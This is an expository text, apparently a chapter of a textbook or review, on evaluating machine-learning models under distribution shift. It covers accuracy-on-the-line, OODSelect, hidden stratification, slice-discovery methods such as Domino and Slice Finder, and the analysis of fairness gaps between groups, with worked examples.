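A rising line could also mean that the benchmark never makes shortcuts harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of many popular benchmarks. They think this explains both the line and why the specialised methods rarely beat standard training (ERM) on DomainBed or WILDS.

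An invented example shows how far a shortcut has to weaken before it does harm. Suppose a classifier can recognise a bird by its shape, which is right 90% of the time everywhere, or by the background, which is right 95% of the time in the training data. If it uses the background for a fraction $p$ of the images, and the background is right with probability $r$ in the shifted data, then

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 0.90 + 0.05\,p, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 0.90 + (r - 0.90)\,p.$$

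With $r = 0.93$, the background has become less reliable, but models that use it more still do better on both tests. The points slope upward, so a method that removed the shortcut would appear harmful. The slope turns negative only when $r$ falls below 0.90. At $r = 0.60$, a model that uses only the background has the highest ID accuracy, 95%, and the lowest OOD accuracy, 60%.

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), derives a condition of this kind. A benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlation reverses in the shifted data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The paper shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive linear relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift.

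Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what researchers use it for. iWildCam gives a relevant answer to an ecologist who wants to know how well a species classifier will do on new cameras, whether or not ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. A researcher who claims that a method removes spurious correlations needs a test on which relying on those correlations lowers accuracy.

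A rising line also doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless. Models differ in general skill as well as in how much they use shortcuts. A model that is better at recognising birds scores higher on both tests, so if models differ mostly in that skill, the line will rise even though the shortcut lowers every model's accuracy under shift.

### How OODSelect finds reversed subsets

Salaudeen and a different group of co-authors looked for reversals inside benchmarks that show the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method called OODSelect, which searches the OOD test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Here is an invented case with four models and 1,000 OOD examples:

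| Model | ID accuracy | 800 of the examples | Other 200 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| D | 90% | 85% | 30% | 74% |

The overall accuracies rise steadily with ID accuracy, while accuracy on the 200 examples falls by half.

OODSelect starts from a matrix $Z$ with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A vector $s$ marks the chosen examples with 1 and the rest with 0, so model $i$'s accuracy on the subset is $(Zs)_i / \lVert s\rVert_1$, where $\lVert s\rVert_1$ is the number of chosen examples. For a fixed subset size $S$, the goal is to make the correlation across models as negative as possible:

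$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d} \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert s\rVert_1 = S.$$

Both accuracies are probits. Nobody could try every subset of 70,000 X-rays, so the researchers let each example have a weight between 0 and 1 and replace the size limit with a penalty:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d} \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2.$$

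Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights at once. It may miss the best subset, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, including old and new network designs, with and without pretraining. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the correlations they report. The next table shows the largest subset for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

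| Dataset | OOD examples | Correlation, all | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
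| VLCS (photos) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photos) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. One of the paper's plots gives a correlation of −0.60 for the 55,000-image subset, but its full table gives −0.46. The conclusion holds with either value, since the correlation for 50,000 images is −0.83.

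In Terra Incognita, the correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift is −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photos, but the rank correlation is only −0.22. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their findings. That holds for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but on PACS and Camelyon17's hospital 5 the correlation is negative while the rank correlation is positive, probably because of a few unusual models.

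Neither of these two Camelyon17 hospitals is the official WILDS test hospital, which supplied 85,054 patches. This difference in hospitals may help explain why these models show a strong overall trend while Miller and colleagues found none.

### Did the search create the reversal?

The obvious objection is that choosing a subset to reverse a correlation will itself produce the reversal. Suppose 1,000 models got each of 10,000 examples right or wrong by coin flip, regardless of their ID accuracy. By chance, correctness on some examples would correlate slightly negatively with ID accuracy. If a researcher kept the half of the examples with the most negative correlations, accuracy on that half would have a correlation of about −0.87 with ID accuracy.

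Testing new models would expose the mistake, because their coin flips would be independent of the selection and the correlation would average zero. Measuring the result on separate models is therefore the most important control in the study, and the large reversals remained on those models. The separate models may still be near-copies of those used for the search. On the chest X-rays, the researchers repeated the test using different network families for the search and the measurement, and the reversal became weaker but remained.

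Random subsets of the same size almost always kept the positive correlation, so using fewer examples doesn't reverse it by itself. The team also tested whether OODSelect just picks hard examples, by selecting the examples that the most models got wrong. The paper describes the correlation on these as near zero, but the values in its full table range from −0.51 to 0.99. The correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.98 on the 7,500 OODSelect chose, so difficulty can explain at most part of that result. At Camelyon17's hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest patches and +0.26 on the 2,500 OODSelect chose.

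These controls don't rule out wrong labels. In a two-class task, a model that is truly right 70% of the time matches a wrong label 30% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time matches it only 10% of the time. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled examples, and new models will show the same pattern. Ambiguous images can have the same effect. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) shows a photo labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the more accurate models detect the ball, which leads them away from the official label.

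Kaplun and colleagues had already built a reversed test set with this problem in mind. They started from images in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 and removed most wrong or ambiguous labels by keeping only the images that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly. From each category they took the 100 images on which a small network's accuracy fell the most as its overall accuracy rose. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. A different network design showed the same reversal even with most wrong labels removed, so wrong labels are not the only cause of such patterns. In pretrained models, accuracy on these images was positively correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

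OODSelect has no such filter, but one of its results suggests that wrong labels are not the main explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on the benchmark. On the selected subsets, these models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the labels were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored lower on these subsets too. The evidence is indirect, because these models may have seen the public datasets and their labels during pretraining.

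The size of a subset can also mislead. In the invented example, suppose 300 of the 800 examples are so easy that all four models get them right. Adding them to the 200 reversed examples gives accuracies of 84%, 80%, 76% and 72%. The order is still perfectly reversed, even though all four models do equally well on 300 of the 500 examples. So the chest X-ray result doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the images. A correlation also doesn't measure how many percentage points separate the models' accuracies.

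Finally, the study tested new models but not new examples. It shows that new models repeat the reversal on the same X-rays, but it provides no rule for telling whether a new X-ray belongs to the affected subset. The study found only weak clues to what the selected examples have in common. Of the selected X-rays, 68% had the label "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% overall. Descriptions written by AI models were inconsistent, and one described the everyday photos in VLCS as "x-ray or radiographic".

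The reversals in the chest X-rays and CivilComments therefore probably reflect how these models really behave, but the study hasn't shown that spurious correlations cause them. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the positive line is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. In the conference version, they write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

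### Running the check on a new dataset

A developer can plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for existing models, including versions saved during training. Teney and colleagues recommend looking at each training run separately, since differences between runs can hide a decline in OOD accuracy within a run. The plot is most useful at the high end of ID accuracy, where the candidates for release are. If OOD accuracy levels off or falls there, the developer needs OOD validation data to decide when to stop training.

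It makes sense to repeat the plot for each labelled group before searching for unlabelled subsets, because a developer who finds a reversal in a known group, such as one hospital's patients, immediately knows which future cases to worry about. Developers can then use OODSelect to look for reversals that the labels miss, but it requires hundreds of trained models, and reproducing the experiments took between 106 and 350 GPU-hours per dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets, so researchers using the same benchmarks can report accuracy on those subsets without repeating the search.

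## Finding failing groups that nobody labelled

OODSelect compares hundreds of models, but most developers have only one and want to know in plain words which cases it gets wrong. They often can't learn this from the labels in a test set, because one label can cover cases that the model handles very differently. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

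### Hidden subtypes in X-rays

Their most worrying example was collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model recognised these much better than the others, probably because it used the drain as a shortcut. It therefore did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which are life-threatening and most need to be diagnosed.

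| Task | Score | All cases | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 87% | 94% with a drain, 77% without |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUROC | 91% | 98% with hardware such as metal plates, 76% with degenerative disease |
| Hip fracture | Recall | 98.1% | 90.0% for subtle fractures, 91.1% for fractures of the femoral neck |

Easy cases can inflate an overall score too. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* covers a model that judges whether a tube is in the right place. The model scored better on the whole dataset than on images with tubes, because most images had no tube and the model recognised that easily.

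Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for subtypes in three ways. For the hip fractures, a radiologist labelled subtypes chosen in advance. This gives clear groups, but only those that an expert thinks of. Cases that are hard for doctors also may not be hard for a model. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, unassisted readers found 78.4% of lung opacities in X-rays that showed medical devices and 90.2% in those that didn't. The software alone found 100% in X-rays with devices and 96.7% in those without.

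A radiologist found the problem with drains by looking through the model's errors. This takes less work than labelling every subtype, but a reviewer can easily miss a pattern in a rare subtype.

The third way was to find groups with a clustering algorithm. The team used the model's internal features to sort the test images in one class into two to five clusters, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. The same method failed on the bone and joint images, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

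### Searching recorded attributes

Automated searches of this kind go by the name of slice discovery, where a slice is a group of examples with something in common. If a dataset records many attributes, an algorithm can search through combinations of them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present a tool called Slice Finder, which works as follows:

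1. Form a group for each single attribute value, such as "married".
2. Compare the average loss in each group $S$ with the average loss in the rest of the data, $S'$.
3. Report the groups where the difference is both large and statistically significant.
4. Add one more attribute to each of the remaining groups, and repeat until there are as many findings as the user asked for.

The measure of size in step 3 is

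$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar\ell_S - \bar\ell_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is a group's average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its losses. A value of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. For a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, the largest group found was 14,065 married people, with $\phi = 0.58$.

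In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis present DivExplorer, which checks every combination of attribute values that covers at least a chosen share of the data. They applied it to COMPAS, whose scores predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The false positive rate was 8.8% overall but 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, who made up 13% of the data.

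Slice Finder stops adding attributes to a group once it has reported it, so it can miss a worse group inside. Pastor and colleagues showed this with artificial data with ten binary attributes. They made the classifier wrong on half the records whose first three attributes were equal and right on all other records. Its error rate is then 12.5% overall and also 12.5% for any single attribute value. The rate is 25% in groups defined by two of the three attributes having the same value, and 50% in groups defined by all three having the same value. With its default settings, Slice Finder reported the six two-attribute groups and stopped. DivExplorer found the two three-attribute groups, as did Slice Finder with a higher threshold for $\phi$.

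An exhaustive search produces far too many results to read. On the census data, DivExplorer returned 4,534 combinations. Forty remained after dropping those in which at least one attribute changed the false positive rate by 5 points or less.

In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) search for groups in which two populations, such as men and women with similar features, have different outcomes. Their method, DiffSub, favours large groups and penalises those in which other features still affect the outcome. The penalty makes DiffSub less likely to report a difference between the populations that is really due to another feature, such as age. They also used DiffSub to compare the errors of two models.

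### Clustering in a learned representation

Photos and text often come with few recorded attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore cluster examples by their content. Their method first uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, $z_i$, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. It then looks for slices $S_j$ that maximize

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

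where $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. With $\gamma = 0$, only content matters. A higher value puts more weight on grouping images with the same kind of mistake. *AIA²* (2026), which clusters text in a similar way, explains why both parts are necessary: content alone ignores the model's behaviour, and predictions alone lump unrelated inputs together.

Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. CLIP represents phrases and images as vectors in the same space, so Domino averages the vectors of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for their class, and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the result.

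To test slice discovery methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known group on which the model did badly. The group was rare in training, went against a correlation in the training data, or had many wrong labels. Domino recovered the group in 36% of cases, and no earlier method did so in more than 23%. For everyday photos, Domino's top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group. When the problem was a correlation, sorting images by correct and predicted class worked better than Domino's clustering.

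A real model may also fail on groups that nobody planted, so a method that misses the planted group may have found a real one instead. The researchers therefore repeated the test with simulated predictions, which had no other systematic errors. Even so, at a 36% recovery rate, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no failing groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give developers a false sense of security.

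*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) changed Domino's clustering so that it no longer uses the correct answers and can also assign new, undiagnosed patients to groups. The groups were formed on validation data, and accuracy was measured on separate test images. On chest X-rays, a model that detects enlarged hearts scored below 60% in some groups and around 90% in most. Groups based on 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, showed no such failures.

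The groups still depend partly on the model's predictions, which can make a gap look more meaningful than it is. One group of skin lesions had 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, and the model's accuracy on it was 5%. Calling all 738 malignant would give an accuracy of 2%, so the group could be little more than a collection of false alarms. But the skin lesion groups also closely matched visible features such as colour and size, which suggests that the clustering picked up more than the predictions.

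### Starting from a description

Some newer methods describe the images before searching for failing groups, so every group they find has a meaning. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes and possible values for them, then looks for values associated with errors. For road photos, an attribute might be the weather and a value might be "snow". *HiBug2* also predicts failing groups that are absent from the data it searched. Classifiers' performance fell by up to 64.6% on these groups, but a drop that large was not typical.

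*CASPER* (2026) describes a related method, LADDER, which retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind a model's errors. It then uses similarity scores to estimate which images have each attribute, so nobody has to label the images. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to individual objects within an image. It uses a language model to generate guesses about where a detector might fail, a vision-language model to find matching objects, and a statistical test to check whether the detector does worse on them.

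In all these methods, a second model supplies the descriptions, and it may name something that played no part in the error. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those to predict the diagnosis. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong diagnoses and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. It ranks the resulting slices higher if their members are similar and have the same wrong answer, which helps to set aside random errors. CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods, but it can't explain a network that has no concept layer.

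### How a convincing group can be false

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery leads people to correct conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photos from each slice and described a group of photos in which they thought the model failed to detect an object, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered photos that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that object in general.

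By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for another clustering method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of errors. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance. The researchers apparently drew the matching photos from the same pool that the algorithms had searched, so the true success rates may be lower.

Slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to be real. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two methods. This is probably because the algorithms look for errors and leave out similar photos that the model gets right. Suppose a model misses 10% of skiers in every kind of weather, including 20 of 200 in fog. An algorithm that groups those 20 misses together makes fog look like the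 cause. CB-SLICE has the same risk because it clusters only errors.

Other slices have no clear meaning. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

A slice may also consist of mislabelled examples, as with OODSelect. The standard tests don't penalise methods for returning such slices. Chung and colleagues planted failing groups by flipping half the labels in them, and one of the three types of slice in the Domino benchmark has wrong labels by design. Finding such groups helps clean the data, but the remedy is to correct the labels.

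When a search tests many groups, some will score badly by chance. Slice Finder limits these false findings with a method called alpha-investing, which uses part of an error budget on each test and adds to the budget after each discovery. This works even if nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be, but it can't detect wrong labels.

### Confirming a candidate on fresh data

A developer can guard against all these problems by treating the search result as a hypothesis and testing it on data that the search didn't use:

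1. Set aside the confirmation data before the search, keeping each patient, camera or other source on one side of the split.
2. Describe the candidate group in words that don't refer to the model's answers.
3. Have at least two people pick out every fresh example that fits, without seeing the model's predictions. If they often disagree, the description is too vague.
4. Have them check the correct answers for those examples, and for a sample of the others.
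5. Compare the model's accuracy on the group with its accuracy on the rest, allowing for the number of candidates tested.

Suppose a search for failures in a road sign classifier yields five candidate groups. One is a cluster of 30 photos of signs partly covered by snow, and the model got 12 of them right (40%). Reviewers then find 120 photos that fit this description among 2,000 fresh ones, and the model gets 84 right (70%). They discard 20 of the 120 because the label is wrong or nobody could read the sign. The model is right on 75% of the remaining 100, compared with 91% of the other 1,880 photos.

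The difference is 16 points, with a standard error of 4.4. With five candidates, the developer needs a 99% interval, which runs from about 5 to 27 points. The failure is real, but much milder than it appeared in the original cluster.

In the search, the model also scored 60% on 20 photos of signs at dusk. On fresh examples from this group, it gets 132 of 150 right (88%), which is 2 points below its accuracy on the rest of the data. The 99% interval for this difference runs from 5 points better to 9 points worse, so the developer has no good evidence of a problem with dusk. A moderate problem is still possible, and ruling it out would take more photos.

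The slowest step is finding the examples that belong to a group. Zhang, Wald and colleagues reduced this work for errors in toxicity classification in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). A person labels the errors whose group membership is most uncertain to the algorithm, which then predicts the membership of the others. For several groups, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. The method sorts only errors, so a developer would still have to find the group's correctly classified comments to measure the group's error rate.

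## Working out why one group scores lower

A confirmed gap in scores between two groups may come from wrong labels, too few training examples or a shortcut the model learned. Even the best possible model built from the available data may still have the gap. These causes need different remedies, and some remedies close the gap only by making the model worse for the higher-scoring group.

### A gap in the best possible model

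Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. Some patients' records make the outcome fairly clear, and the best prediction for them is right 95% of the time. For the rest, the best prediction is right 60% of the time. Both figures are the same for younger and older patients, but older patients have more of the uncertain cases:

| | Clear cases | Uncertain cases | Best possible accuracy |
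|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% |
| Older patients | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67% |

No model that uses only these records can exceed 67% accuracy for older patients, so equal accuracy would require lowering it for younger patients. Reversing the model's predictions for 29% of younger patients' clear cases would do this, but it would add 210 errors per 1,000 younger patients and help no older patients.

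In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) saw something similar in real models. They tried three training methods that penalize differences in error rates between ethnic groups. A strong enough penalty removed the differences but made performance worse for every group.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

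$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g.$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias is the error from systematically missing the best prediction, for example because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that depends on which examples were in the training set. If noise differs between groups, a model can have equal error rates across them only if it is given new information or makes extra errors on at least one group.

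### Four ways groups can differ

The way groups differ determines which scores the best model would equalize across them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish four simple cases in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They call these cases shifts, meaning differences between groups rather than between training and test data.

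| Type | Differs between groups | Same in both groups | Best model without group membership equalizes | Best model with group membership equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of features | Risk for given features | Meaning of a score | Meaning of a score |
| Outcome shift | Risk for given features | Mix of features | Neither | Meaning of a score |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Features of people with a given outcome | True and false positive rates | Meaning of a score |
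| Presentation shift | Features of people with a given outcome | How common the outcome is | Neither | Meaning of a score |

A score has the same meaning in two groups if, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% have the outcome. "Neither" means that the best model doesn't guarantee either kind of equality, though either could occur by coincidence. None of the four cases guarantees equal accuracy.

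The hospital example is a covariate shift. Outcome shift can arise when a cause is missing from the data. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and affect many diagnoses. Presentation shift occurs when a disease is equally common in two groups but looks different, perhaps because breast tissue hides part of the lungs on an X-ray.

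Under label shift, where groups differ in how common each label is, a model can do equally well in two groups on one score and differently on another. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy people in each of two towns. Half the people tested in the first town are sick, compared with a tenth in the second. The true and false positive rates are the same in both towns, but accuracy is 85% in the first and 81% in the second, and precision falls from 82% to 33%. If the model were also given the town, the best predictions would label fewer people sick where the disease is rare, and the true and false positive rates would no longer match.

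Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. The framework also assumes that predicting accurately for every group is the right goal, which could be false if the predictions are used in a biased way.

### Comparing groups after matching

In the hospital example, the gap disappears when younger and older patients with equally clear records are compared. Buolamwini and Gebru made a simple comparison of this kind in Gender Shades when they looked at the South African portraits separately. Pfohl and colleagues use a more general method, weighted evaluation:

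1. Choose what to match on, such as the input features, the true outcome or the model's score. Call it $V$.
2. Train a second model to estimate the probability that a person with a given $V$ belongs to group $g$.
3. Give every person in the test set, from all groups, that probability as a weight: $w_i = P(g \mid V_i)$.
4. Compute the weighted average of the performance measure $m_i$, and subtract it from the group's actual average $\bar m_g$:

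$$T_g = \bar m_g - \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

5. Resample the test set many times to get a confidence interval for $T_g$.

If the hospital has equally many younger and older patients, 20% of the clear cases and 80% of the uncertain ones are older. Weighted by these shares, accuracy in the whole population is $0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 67\%$, the same as for older patients. $T_g$ is therefore zero, and the mix of cases explains the gap.

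A badly trained model can also have a $T_g$ of zero. Suppose a model is right on only 50% of the uncertain cases in both groups. Older patients lose 8 points of accuracy and younger ones lose 2, but $T_g$ is still zero. The method can't distinguish a gap that no model could avoid from one that better training would reduce.

The method can also understate a real difference, because the comparison population includes the group being tested. If the model scored 52% on older patients' uncertain cases and 60% on younger patients', $T_g$ would be only −1.3 points. Reweighting the younger patients alone to match the older ones would show a gap of 6.4 points. But direct comparisons between groups become unstable when some kinds of cases are very rare in one of them.

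The comparison also needs overlap between groups. Software can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so if we matched on the whole image, the "population" for women would consist almost entirely of women, and $T_g$ would be near zero whatever the model did.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known differences between groups. For models that didn't use group membership, matching on features explained the gaps only under covariate shift or when the groups barely overlapped, and matching on the true outcome explained them only under label shift. Both results agreed with the theory.

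They then used California census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For income, matching on features such as occupation and working hours explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly. For insurance, matching on features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

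The income result doesn't show that the gap is harmless. If discrimination affects which jobs people get, matching on occupation removes part of its effect from the comparison.

### When the data leave people out

All these comparisons can mislead if some people are more likely than others to be in the dataset. In one of the simulations, the dataset included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of the people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other.

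Suppose the first group is men, the second is women, and some men and women have identical features and a true risk of 50%. In the data, the men's risk appears to be $0.25/(0.25+0.40) = 38\%$ and the women's $0.125/(0.125+0.40) = 24\%$. A model that learns these figures will look well calibrated on test data from the same source, although it underestimates the risk for both groups, and more so for women. Matching men and women on features would still wrongly suggest that their risks differ.

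The damage from selection bias depends on what determines who gets into the data. If selection depends only on the features and group membership, the best model that uses both still predicts correctly for the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, that model's scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with the features or the group, a given score can mean different things in different groups. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from the selected data alone, so they need to know how the records were collected.

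*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) demonstrates the problem using data on New York police stops. The researchers adjusted classifiers to have equal error rates among the people police had stopped. They then estimated error rates for the city's whole population and found that the classifiers still disadvantaged the groups police had disproportionately targeted.

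### The stop-and-frisk study

The police stops that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS came from the same program. Their data covered 506,283 stops from 2009 to 2012 in which officers suspected a pedestrian of having a weapon. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of the stops. A logistic regression model predicted whether they would find one from information available before the stop, such as the officer's reasons for making it.

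The team trained on stops from the first two years and tested on the last two. Precision was far lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones, even in a second model trained only on Black pedestrians. Both models learned from 155,929 stops, with the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons:

| Training data | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
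| Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

A similar experiment compared boroughs. Precision was 7.5% in the Bronx and 22.4% in Manhattan. Training only on Bronx stops did not improve precision there, which was 7.4%.

This is strong evidence that training on the wrong mix of people didn't cause the gaps. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. If officers stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, the recorded reasons will be less useful for predicting who has a weapon.

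The evidence for noise is weaker, because precision also depends on how common weapons are. The team cites a finding that Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were five times less likely to have one than white people stopped for the same reason. As in the example of the two towns, that difference could produce a large gap in precision even if the model distinguished armed from unarmed people equally well in both groups. The study also used only one simple type of model, and a more flexible one might have found patterns this one missed.

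### Four checks, in order

**Label quality** comes first because every later check relies on the labels. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time in two groups will score 86% in the group where 5% of the labels are wrong and 74% in the group where 20% are wrong. To check for label errors, experts can relabel a sample from each group without seeing the model's predictions.

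Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 X-ray reports that software had labelled as showing no abnormality. The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also did badly. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the age gap, although older patients' additional illnesses could make both labelling and prediction harder.

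Systematic label errors are harder to spot, because a model can learn them and then score well on a test that contains the same errors. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that used past healthcare costs to represent patients' needs, even though unequal access to care made costs a racially biased measure. Testing patients in some groups less often can also distort the labels. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) found that this can create performance gaps when patterns of risk differ between groups, but not when they are the same.

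The developer can next check for **intrinsic difficulty** by comparing the model's score on the group with the score of a model trained on plenty of data from that group, as in the in-distribution (ID) comparisons that control for difficulty. Petersen and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including collapsed lung.

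Breast tissue could explain this, but a later analysis cited in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) suggests that biology may not be the main cause. That analysis points to label errors, recording quality and other factors that differ between the sexes. A task can therefore be harder for one group in one dataset without being inherently harder for that group.

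Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can create a gap between groups, even with unlimited data for both. When a measurement is unreliable, a model relies more on what is typical overall, which may not fit an unusual group.

Better features can reduce this kind of gap. Chen and colleagues found that a model predicting who earns over $50,000 missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16% of such men. They suggest that recording more detailed job categories could help.

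**The amount of training data** matters if the group's error is still falling as the developer adds examples. Chen and colleagues train models on increasingly large samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_g(n_g) \approx \alpha_g n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples $n_g$ grows, and $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. In the income model, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. The curves implied that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data. For a model that predicted ratings from book reviews, the team estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. Such estimates are uncertain because they extend the curve beyond the data.

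A group's size alone is a poor predictor of a model's error rate for that group. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care had its lowest error rate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%.

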